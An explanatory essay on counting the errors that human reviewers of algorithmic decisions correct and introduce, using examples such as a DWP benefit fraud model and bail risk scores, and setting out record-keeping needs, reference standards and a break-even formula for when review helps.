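# Counting the errors that human reviewers of algorithmic decisions correct and the errors they introduce

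## How a human reviewer can both remove and add errors

Public bodies, hospitals, courts and firms use software to score or sort people, for example by flagging benefit claims that look fraudulent, defendants who are likely to miss a court date, or scans that show a tumour. Where the stakes are high, a person usually checks the software's result before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. This is known by names such as human review, human oversight and "human in the loop". Its best-known purpose is to catch the software's mistakes. But a person who can change a wrong result can also change a right one, so review both removes and adds errors, and nobody can tell whether it helps by counting only the errors it removes.

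### A benefit request, a score and a caseworker

New claimants of Universal Credit, a British state benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot cover their bills before the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, granted 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. Some requests are fraudulent. According to the fairness assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a machine-learning model checks requests before payment and refers those it rates as high risk to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines each one. Requests that no fraud control flags go through automatically.

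The *algorithm output* is the decision, score or label that the software gives before any person changes it, in this case the high-risk flag or its absence. The *reviewer* is the person with authority to change that output in a particular case, here the employee. The *final decision* is the one that takes effect, here whether the claimant gets the money. An *override* is a reviewer's change to the output, whether the change is right or wrong. A flag can be right or wrong only if it is treated as a decision, so here a flag means "decline" and no flag means "pay", as though the software acted alone.

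Suppose the employee reviews four flagged requests. Two come from honest people, so the flags are wrong, and the employee pays one and declines one. The other two come from fraudsters, so the flags are right, and the employee declines one but pays the other after being deceived by a forged document. These are the only four possible outcomes when a case has two possible answers.

| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
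|---|---|---|
| Algorithm output wrong | Correction (honest claimant flagged, then paid) | Missed error (honest claimant flagged, then declined) |
| Algorithm output right | Right output left alone (fraudster flagged, then declined) | Introduced error (fraudster flagged, then paid) |

An override can be a correction or an introduced error, which are in opposite corners of this table. A count of overrides therefore measures how often reviewers stepped in, but not whether they should have. Agreement is just as ambiguous, because it includes both correct outputs left alone and errors the reviewer missed. Where there are more than two possible answers, as when software calculates an amount of money, a reviewer can also replace one wrong figure with another, which leaves the number of errors unchanged but may change the harm.

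Some features of the British system make the table harder to fill in. DWP does not tell employees a request's risk rating or that the model referred it, and it mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests. An employee can therefore override the model without knowing it. If the model fails to flag a fraudulent request, DWP pays it without an employee looking at it, unless the request is in the control group or another fraud check catches it, so review can do little about that kind of mistake.

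A more serious difficulty is that DWP counts a flag as correct if the employee went on to decline the request, which treats the employee's decision as always right. If the employee turns away an honest claimant, the flag counts as a success for the model. If the employee pays a fraudster, the flag counts as a false alarm, just as it would if the claimant were honest. This leaves the right-hand column of the table empty. Appeals might reveal some of the missing errors, since a separate public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, confirms that claimants can appeal against payment decisions in the ordinary way. But only people who were turned away have a reason to appeal.

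DWP calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard", but its published figures are not enough to determine whether its employees decide well. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, and had given a similar assurance, that staff would make all the decisions.

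### Why reviewers have the power to override

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) describes a conflict faced by caseworkers, judges and police officers, who apply general policy to particular people. They should treat everyone alike, which calls for fixed rules, but they should also respond to each person's circumstances, which calls for discretion. Software applies fixed rules consistently but offers very little discretion.

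The most practical argument for letting a person override an algorithm is that the person may know something the algorithm does not. A caseworker can read a letter or telephone a landlord, while the score reflects only the data fed into the algorithm. A related argument is that an algorithm follows rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to cases its designers did not foresee. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists the handling of such cases among the hopes that people place in oversight. Others are that a person will bring ethical considerations and social norms to a decision, and that person and machine together will decide better than either alone.

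Accountability is a different sort of reason for human review, because it does not depend on reviewers being more accurate than the software. Someone who loses a benefit or goes to prison has a claim to a decision that a human will answer for, and automated systems often leave people without notice of a decision or any real means to contest it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, in sentencing, provided that the judge kept discretion over the sentence. Someone who accepts the accountability argument could reasonably tolerate a few extra errors to have a human make the decision, but would presumably want to know how many.

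Reviewers can override the output for bad reasons as well as good ones. The caseworker who reads the letter may also act on a hunch, prejudice or tiredness, and in the file such an override looks the same as one based on the letter. Some of the resulting errors are noise, where two reviewers, or one reviewer on two different days, treat similar cases differently. Others come from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. Green cites studies in which American judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a minority of judges who made better decisions than the algorithm, perhaps because they were better at using facts it lacked.

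Reviewers also miss errors because of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully oneself. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that people relied on an algorithm too much when their own insight was worth more and too little when it was worth less, so the same reviewer can make both mistakes on different cases.

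One reason to expect this is that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging the quality of an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

### The broken leg

The classic example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgment with simple statistical rules. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a modern reading of it. A table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will rightly lower the prediction to nearly zero, because the table, though usually a good guide, doesn't include this rare fact.

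Meehl accepted that experts can notice exceptions such as a broken leg, but he asked how often they notice them correctly. If Glotz stays at home on ten of a hundred Fridays, always predicting that he will go out produces ten errors. A reviewer who overrides the prediction only on the Fridays when he has a broken leg removes an error each time. A reviewer who overrides it on ten Fridays because of a feeling unrelated to Glotz's plans will, on average, pick one Friday when he stays in and nine when he goes out. This corrects one error and introduces nine, so the total rises from ten to eighteen, however sure the reviewer feels. Meehl's reply to the expert who insists on an exception was "Why should we care whether you think this one is different", and he proposed counting how often such guesses come true.

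When researchers have compared experts with mechanical rules, the experts have seldom done better. Recht reports two large compilations of such comparisons. In the first, by Grove and colleagues (2000), mechanical rules beat clinical judgment by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% of 136 comparisons, the two performed about equally in 48%, and clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6%. In the second, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), the statistical method did better in 52% of 48 comparisons and the clinician in 10%.

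Recht thinks the rules of the contest made this nearly inevitable. The expert and the formula receive the same recorded data, and the judge scores them on their average success. The best prediction for everyone in a group with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A table of past rates gives that frequency, as long as the future resembles the past. An expert restricted to the same data can then only match the best prediction or do worse.

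That reasoning also shows where a reviewer could still help. A reviewer may have information from outside the data, such as the broken leg. The future may also stop resembling the past, and Recht notes that statistical rules become outdated quickly, yet some medical risk scores stay in use for decades. His deeper objection is that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no average score captures, and that the person affected cares about one case, not the mean. This objection applies to any tally of right and wrong decisions. Choosing carefully what to count as an error and how heavily to weigh it can answer the objection in part, though probably not in full.

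The two compilations also compared experts with formulas, but they did not measure what happens when an expert, like a reviewer, sees the formula's answer and may change it. Green collects more direct evidence on this. He cites several experiments in which people who had an algorithm's advice predicted better than people without it, but were typically wrong about when and how to depart from it. They saw more exceptions, which Meehl called "broken legs", than there were.

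### What the law asks of reviewers

Legislators have mostly assumed that human reviewers are useful. Green gathered 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned contested American risk scores, either those used in criminal justice or one used in child welfare.

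Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, following the model of Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Almost any human involvement, including a rubber stamp, satisfies the wording of such rules. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it, though they suggest that a reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh other relevant information.

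Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The first is a lack of supporting evidence, since most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. Even measures meant to make oversight "meaningful" do poorly. Explanations of an output, for instance, can lead people to trust it more when it is wrong. The second flaw follows from the first. If review does not work but people believe it does, it makes a faulty algorithm look safe to adopt and shifts blame for failures from the officials who chose the system to the staff who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation and said the technology had not failed, though by his own admission it was wrong 96% of the time.

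Some of the guidance goes further and treats frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its decisions. That concern is fair, but the test only measures how often reviewers override the algorithm, so a reviewer could pass it by changing correct decisions to wrong ones.

Sterz and colleagues take Green's criticism seriously but describe the research on the first flaw as mixed, pointing to cases in which human operators caught automated errors. Green himself notes that staff using the child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its mistakes. Much of the experimental work also tested lay people on simulated decisions, so its results may not apply well to trained caseworkers who can read the file and make phone calls. The evidence therefore does not show that review always fails, but it does undercut the assumption that review works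 unless proven otherwise. Lawmakers have continued to make that assumption in the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight for high-risk systems and whose final text the European Parliament approved in March 2024.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, an approach he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing that the tool suits the decision, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is for the stakes involved. If people are to oversee the tool, the agency would also have to provide evidence that they can, first from experiments with lay people and then from experiments with the practitioners who will do the job, and a plan for monitoring those practitioners afterwards. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could refuse to allow the algorithm. Green cites as a precedent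 a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He adds that some objections to an algorithm, such as that it expands surveillance, would remain even if people oversaw it perfectly.

The rest of the evidence he asks for is a comparison that an agency can make for any system it runs. The agency would check whether the final decisions, with the reviewer in place, contain fewer errors or do less harm than the algorithm's outputs would have alone.

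## Deciding what counts as an error and what would have happened without review

To make the comparison Green asks for, an agency must know what would have happened in each case without review and whether each decision was right. Both depend on choices the agency makes, and different choices can turn a success into a failure even when the decisions stay the same. The agency should put these choices in writing before anyone sees the results.

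### Final decisions against recorded outputs

Comparing each final decision with the algorithm's output for the same case shows what review does. If the software gives a yes or a no, that is the output. If it gives a score, the reviewer has nothing to override until someone has decided which scores lead to which action. The *working threshold* is the cut-off in force when the reviewer saw the case.

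Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky's bail courts that shows how whether a decision counts as an override can depend on the policy. Judges there already received a prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, but a judge who set money bail for a moderate-risk defendant was using her discretion in May and overriding a recommendation in July. If the policy had covered only low-risk defendants, the July decision would not have been an override either.

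An agency may also have chosen its threshold on the assumption that a person would review the case. DWP, for instance, would be very unlikely to refuse everyone its model flags without an employee's review. Counting each flag as a refusal therefore attributes many wrong refusals to the software and credits the employee with easy corrections. It is then worth counting errors and corrections twice, at the working threshold and at the stricter one the agency would use if the software decided alone. This is feasible because anyone with the old inputs can rerun an algorithm on past cases, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, though nobody can do the same with a person.

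Much of the research on people and algorithms asks whether staff decide better with the software's help than without it. That comparison matters to an agency that is thinking of buying the software, but it does not show whether staff improve on the software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that tested people alone, people with an AI's prediction, and the AI alone on several tasks. The results for two of the tasks, converted to errors per 100 cases, are below.

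| Errors per 100 cases | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 19 | 10 | 27 |

On the hotel reviews, people with the AI's help made 14 fewer errors than people alone but four more than the AI alone. The arrangement was therefore a success as help for people but a failure as a review of the AI. On the bird photographs it succeeded on both counts, since people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

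Whether people with AI perform better often depends on what they are compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. *Man and machine* reports the same pattern in Green and Chen's laboratory study of risk predictions.

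In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) express the total loss from a set of decisions as the sum of the loss from following every recommendation and the loss that people add or avoid by departing from the recommendations. Counting the errors that reviewers correct and introduce measures only the second part. This count is useful even where the law forbids software to decide alone, because it shows the agency how many errors human review adds or prevents on balance.

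### Later outcomes

Next the agency needs a *reference standard*, the source of truth for judging whether an output or a decision was right. The most obvious one is what happened afterwards, such as whether the borrower repaid, the defendant came to court, or the patient turned out to have cancer.

A decision often determines whether anyone finds out if it was wrong. D'Amour once advised a company that made small loans and had repayment records for the applicants its loan officers approved. When the software would have refused one of those applicants, he could check which decision was right. When the software would have approved someone the officer refused, there was no loan and so no repayment to observe. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

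Suppose a lender's officers override the software 70 times. They approve 30 people the software would have refused, of whom 21 repay and nine default, which makes 21 corrections and nine introduced errors. They also refuse 40 people the software would have approved. Those refusals could be anything from 40 corrections to 40 introduced errors, depending on how many of the 40 would have repaid. The net number of errors prevented could therefore be anywhere from 52 to minus 28. Applicants whom both the officer and the software refuse do not widen this range, because review did not change the decision, although some of those refusals may be errors the officer missed.

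Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that if a trial randomly selects which cases people see with a recommendation, researchers can estimate the difference in error rates between people with and without the algorithm, even though neither error rate is observable. For comparisons with the algorithm alone, they can get only upper and lower limits, which are closer together when they use both arms of the trial instead of one. A trial therefore measures the effect of giving people recommendations more precisely than the effect of having people review the algorithm's decisions. To narrow the range further, a lender could make a random few of the 40 disputed loans, if it can absorb the losses, or ask independent experts to judge them.

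Medicine has the same gap. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that datasets limited to patients with complete test results may leave out the low-risk nodules that matter most for avoiding biopsies. They add that the outcome can be the wrong one to measure. Pathologists may confirm a cancer that would never have troubled the patient, so a model can detect it accurately without helping the patient.

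Even a fully known outcome does not settle whether a decision was good. If every defendant in a group has a 10% chance of missing court, about ten in every hundred will miss it even if the judge was right to release them. People find this hard to keep in mind. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the outcomes. Participants rated the thinking behind the same decision more favourably when it had turned out well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20 and found the effect again.

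Outcomes are still a sensible standard for counting total errors, because over many cases chance helps the software and the reviewer about equally. But they are a poor basis for judging whether a caseworker got a single decision wrong. That requires someone to assess what she could have known at the time, without knowing what happened next.

### Expert panels and written rules

A panel of experts can judge cases that have no visible outcome, based on the file as it stood at the time of the decision. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* shows a workable procedure. The researchers drew a random sample of 300 overrides of warnings about medicines that can damage the kidneys. One researcher reviewed each override against written criteria, a physician then reviewed it too, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Agreement between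 the first two reviewers was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reviewers did not know how often each prescriber overrode warnings.

What a panel knows about a case can bias its judgment. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, experts examined mouth lesions, resolved 112 disagreements and found four high-risk lesions that the AI had missed. But they had seen the AI's output, and the paper acknowledges that this may have influenced the reference standard used to evaluate the AI. The reporting guideline *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* requires researchers to disclose whether the people who set the reference standard could see the model's output. A panel used to evaluate human review should see neither the AI's output nor the final decision.

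When hiding the algorithm's output from reviewers is impractical, a smaller test can show whether seeing it affects their judgments. *Digital Registrar* had two pathologists label 893 cancer reports with software suggestions and 196 of the same reports without them. The measure of agreement differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, so the suggestions do not seem to have influenced the pathologists much. This result covers only those pathologists and that task, and it would be rash to assume the same of a benefits office.

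Some decisions have a legally correct answer. For example, a specialist can work out the sum a claimant is entitled to by carefully applying the regulations to the file. Legal correctness is probably the clearest standard for calculations and eligibility checks. It fails when the evidence is false, as with the forged document in the earlier example, and it is of little use where the regulation calls for judgment, with words like "reasonable" or "vulnerable".

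### Planted cases

An agency can also slip cases whose answers it already knows into reviewers' work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest taking cases that independent judges have verified and planting errors in some of them. The correction rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers fix, and the false override rate is the share of clean cases that they change for the worse. The clean cases are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the planted errors alone.

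Measuring false objections takes many clean cases because such objections are rare. Gan and Gan use a standard index, *d′*, to measure how well a reviewer tells errors from clean cases. A reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly objects to one clean case in twenty scores 1.645. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of that score is about 0.25. Raising the number of clean cases to 400 cuts it to 0.16.

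People who know they are being tested may work more carefully, so the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, disguises its test cases as police submissions. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how staff outside the firearms section fire guns, package the bullets as the police would, and aim to submit test cases equal to about 5% of the usual workload. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists a similar method, "mystery shopping", among the options in ICO's *Human review*. In this method, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

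Testers can't use planted cases to learn about errors that nobody thought to plant, or how often real outputs are wrong, since they choose how many errors to plant. The results also depend on the size of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI that rates teaching videos, experts detected 29% of planted errors that were two points out on the rating scale and 55% of those that were four points out. A test made up mostly of large errors will therefore make reviewers look better than they are.

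### Why reviewers should not mark their own overrides

Asking the reviewers is the easiest way to decide what counts as an error, but it is nearly useless. A reviewer overrides an output when she believes it is wrong, and if she looks again with the same information and beliefs, she will usually reach the same answer. DWP's practice of scoring its model against its own employees' decisions has the same flaw.

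Such opinions can be tested in business forecasting, because the software's forecast, the manager's adjustment and the eventual sales are all available. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies, whose staff had adjusted 75% of them by hand. The forecasters usually felt they had good reasons for their changes, but they were too confident that the changes would improve accuracy. Their large adjustments did tend to help.

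### Why agreed cases need checking too

Overrides are easy to find in a log, so auditors tend to check only those. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, the researchers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. That count leaves out the alerts that doctors obeyed, including any false alarm that deprived a patient of a medicine they needed.

Checking only the overrides is enough to calculate the net errors prevented, since corrections and introduced errors are both overrides, but it doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases and override 60, correcting 40 errors and introducing 20. An audit of overrides would find 20 net errors prevented in each. In the first office, the software made only 40 mistakes and the reviewers caught them all. In the second, it made 200 and they missed 160. The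 first office ends up with 20 wrong decisions and the second with 180, and the two would need quite different changes to improve.

A log may overstate how much attention reviewers gave to the people they accepted or rejected in line with the software. ICO guidance on hiring tools describes a manager weighing up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected with a click because of a low score. Both are recorded as human decisions that agree with the software.

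A fair sample therefore draws at random from four groups, defined by whether the output called for action and whether the reviewer agreed with it. The checkers can look at all the overrides if there are few, and at a fraction of the agreed cases, then scale up the number of errors found in that fraction. If an office checks 94 of its 940 agreed cases and finds six wrong, its best estimate is 60 missed errors. The true figure could plausibly be from about 20 to 125, so the office should publish that range with the estimate. Where the software approves cases that no reviewer sees, as DWP's does, a random sample of those cases is the only way to learn about them.

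### Cases that do not fit the table

Some overrides are required by a rule. A probation service, for example, may require close supervision for certain offences whatever the score. The record should name the rule, and the count should list these overrides separately, still checked against the reference standard. The agency could write the rule into the software and get the same decisions without a reviewer, so the errors these overrides correct or introduce should not be attributed to review.

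Overrides that serve a different goal are harder to classify. McLaughlin and Spiess imagine a hiring manager who may know things about an applicant that the algorithm doesn't, but may also prefer people he gets on with. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) distinguishes reviewers who have a different goal from those who share the goal but accidentally choose badly. This distinction is easy to abuse, because a reviewer can explain almost any mistake afterwards as a different goal.

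The agency should therefore list beforehand the aims that reviewers may pursue but the algorithm ignores. A judge who releases a defendant so that a small child has a parent at home may be serving such an aim. The account labels such overrides "other aim", leaves them out of the main tally, and separately reports their number and their effect on the outcome the algorithm predicts. If the aim is not on the list, the override goes in the main tally.

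For cases with no single right answer, panel members should answer separately and record a split as "undetermined". *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, for judging studies of medical chatbots, calls for choosing and justifying the reference standard in advance for this reason, and *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends repeating the analysis under alternative labels. Here, that means calculating the totals once with every undetermined case counted in the reviewer's favor and once with every one counted against. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the experts disagree too much for anyone to tell from these totals whether review helps.

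An error count also has to deal with reviewers who answer "I can't tell." In Houston's blind firearms tests, examiners never matched bullets from different guns and never ruled out a true match, but they called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues count a technically sound "inconclusive" as satisfactory, since some of the bullets were too damaged to support a firmer conclusion. Counting inconclusive answers as failures would turn a perfect record into a bad one. They need to be counted separately, with a check on whether the evidence really was too poor.

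When a decision has more than two possible outcomes, the account should list overrides that replace one wrong answer with another as "wrong to wrong", and give the size and direction of the error before and after. If a claimant should get £420 and the software calculates £300, a caseworker who changes the amount to £350 reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, while one who changes it to £250 makes it larger. For amounts of money, the agency also has to decide beforehand how close counts as right.

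### The minimum record

None of this is possible unless the system stores five things for each case, at the time, whether or not the reviewer changed anything.

| Keep | Without it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm output, with the score, threshold, software version and inputs, and whether the reviewer saw it | Nobody can tell an override from an ordinary decision, and a later re-run may use software that has since changed |
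| The reviewer's first view, if the agency asks for one before showing the output | Agreement out of deference looks the same as independent agreement |
| The final decision, with any later change on appeal kept separately | Corrections made on appeal pass for the reviewer's own |
| The reason for the decision | Policy overrides, other aims and plain mistakes fall into one heap |
| The time the output appeared and the time of the decision | A considered judgment and a click look alike, and a panel cannot tell what the reviewer could have known |

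Recording the reviewer's first view is optional because the comparison with the output works without it, and asking for it takes time and may change how people decide. But it can show when the output misled a reviewer, which the other entries can't. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, against 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. A file with only the final decisions would show the inexperienced readers agreeing with the AI, but wouldn't suggest that most of their readings would have been right without it.

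Reasons are usually the weakest part of the record. In the drug-interaction study, doctors chose "other" from the menu for 98 of the 496 overrides and typed an explanation for only 18. Under ICO guidance, organisations should log overrides with the reasons for them, and the considerations behind the reviewer's final decision. A reason written at the time is much better evidence than one supplied when an auditor asks, since by then the reviewer may know how the case turned out. Even a prompt and detailed reason is only evidence of what the reviewer was thinking, and the reference standard is still needed to determine whether she was right.

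## Counting both kinds of change and finding the break-even point

An agency with a reference standard and a complete record can count the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. Review leaves fewer errors than the algorithm alone only when corrections outnumber introduced errors.

### The net formula

Three rates determine how many there are of each. The algorithm error rate, e, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The other two are the rates that planted cases measure, the correction rate, c, among wrong outputs and the false override rate, f, among right ones. Corrections therefore make up e·c of all cases and introduced errors make up (1 − e)·f, which gives:

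net errors prevented per case = e·c − (1 − e)·f

Suppose an office handles 10,000 cases, with e = 5%, c = 60% and f = 2%. The algorithm gets 500 cases wrong and 9,500 right. The reviewer corrects 300 of the wrong outputs (60%) and changes 190 of the right ones (2%) to wrong. Total errors fall by 110, from 500 to 390. She is 30 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, yet nearly two in five of her overrides are mistakes, because the algorithm produces 19 right outputs for every wrong one.

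Now the supplier improves the algorithm, so that e drops to 2%, and the reviewer carries on exactly as before.

| In 10,000 cases | e = 5% | e = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the algorithm alone | 500 | 200 |
| Corrections | 300 | 120 |
| Introduced errors | 190 | 196 |
| Net errors prevented | 110 | −76 |
| Errors in final decisions | 390 | 276 |

Review now raises the number of errors from 200 to 276. The office could easily miss this, because its final decisions are better than before the improvement. To find the 76 extra errors, it would have to compare those decisions with the new algorithm's outputs.

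Review reduces errors when e·c is larger than (1 − e)·f, or equivalently when c/f is larger than (1 − e)/e. The ratio c/f describes the reviewer and is 30 in both columns. The ratio (1 − e)/e is the number of right outputs for each wrong one, which is 19 at an error rate of 5% and 49 at 2%. The two ratios are equal when e = f/(c + f), here 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. Below this break-even error rate, this reviewer adds more errors than she removes.

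For decisions with two possible answers, an equivalent test uses only the overrides. Review helps if more than half of them are corrections. In the example, corrections make up 61% of overrides before the improvement and 38% after it. Both tests treat a wrongly refused claim and a wrongly paid one as equally bad, an assumption that harm weights remove.

The relevant e is the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees. DWP's employees mostly see requests the model has flagged, and the error rate among flags could be many times the rate among all outputs. An agency that uses the overall error rate in the formula may conclude that its reviewers do harm when they don't.

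Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, derives the same formula for language models that reconsider their own answers without new information. Llama-3.1-8B, on arithmetic problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, each corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the larger one only 5%. Revision still raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points, because 83% of its initial answers were wrong. It lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.1 points, because only 11% of its initial answers were wrong, just under its break-even rate of about 13.5%.

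Reviewers also cost money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether a person should check an entry that software has read from a form. Checking is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the entry is wrong by more than the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. In the 10,000-case office at e = 5%, review lowers that chance from 5% to 3.9%, so a £2 review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about £182. Counting only the 200 missed errors and ignoring the introduced ones would put the chance after review at 2% and the break-even cost of an error at about £67.

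### Sensitivity and criterion

The formula treats c and f separately, although they tend to rise and fall together. A reviewer who tries to catch more errors will override more readily, and some of the extra overrides will reverse correct outputs. *Signal detection theory* separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they act on what they see. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the thing to detect.

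*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Angry people scowl more, but people also scowl when they concentrate, so no degree of scowling shows for certain whether someone is angry. The observer still has to choose how much scowling to require before treating someone as angry.

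A reviewer has the same problem. Suppose she could put a number on how wrong each output looks. The numbers for right outputs follow a bell-shaped curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The curve for wrong outputs has the same shape but a higher average, and the two curves overlap. Her *sensitivity* is the distance between the two averages, the same *d′* that Gan and Gan use for planted cases. Her *criterion* is the number above which she overrides the output.

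If her sensitivity is 2, wrong outputs average 2 on her scale. When she overrides everything above 1, her criterion is one standard deviation below the average for wrong outputs and one above the average for right ones, so she corrects 84% of the wrong outputs and spoils 16% of the right ones. If she overrides only outputs above 2, she corrects just half of the wrong ones but spoils only 2.3% of the right ones.

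| Reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 | Criterion of 1 | Criterion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate (c) | 84% | 50% |
| False override rate (f) | 16% | 2.3% |
| Break-even error rate | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| Corrections in 10,000 cases at e = 5% | 421 | 250 |
| Introduced errors | 1,507 | 216 |
| Net errors prevented | −1,086 | 34 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right decisions from wrong ones in both columns. By waiting for stronger evidence, she makes 171 fewer corrections but introduces 1,291 fewer errors, which turns a large net loss into a small gain. A break-even rate therefore applies to a reviewer using a particular criterion, and it will change if new instructions or a new manager make her more or less willing to overrule the algorithm.

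The break-even point can be high in practice. In *EduPanel*, experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct ratings. If each objection had led to an override, and each override of a planted error had produced the right rating, review would have reduced errors only where more than 18.5% of the AI's ratings were wrong.

The design of the software can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without being told an answer. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group's.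 Those who explored the evidence had about the same criterion as the unaided group.

People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. This gives some reason to doubt that experts would resist the shift, although the participants were members of the public who judged only 20 puzzles each. The criterion also concerned the puzzle, so it does not show how readily people override an AI. The experiment does show that the kinds of mistake people make can change while their overall accuracy stays the same.

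### Why overriding only on strong evidence cannot do net harm

Suppose the probability that an algorithm's output is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows, is p. If she overrides a yes-or-no decision, she removes an error with probability p and adds one with probability 1 − p. The expected net reduction in errors is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. If she overrides only in such cases, the expected net reduction across all her overrides is also positive. If p is never above one half, she never overrides, and the net change is zero.

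How strong the reviewer's evidence must be to raise the probability of an error to one half depends on the algorithm's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the odds that the output is right are 19 to 1 before she looks at the case, so her evidence must be at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. At an error rate of 2%, it must be at least 49 times as likely. Professor Glotz's broken leg would be strong enough evidence in both cases, but a vague feeling about his plans would not.

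The reviewer in the 10,000-case office does not meet this standard. Her rates of 60% and 2% imply that her sensitivity is about 2.3 and that she overrides once the evidence is only eight times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. When e is 5%, an override on evidence that weak has about a 30% chance of being right. She still corrects more errors than she introduces because the evidence for many of her overrides is far stronger than the minimum she requires.

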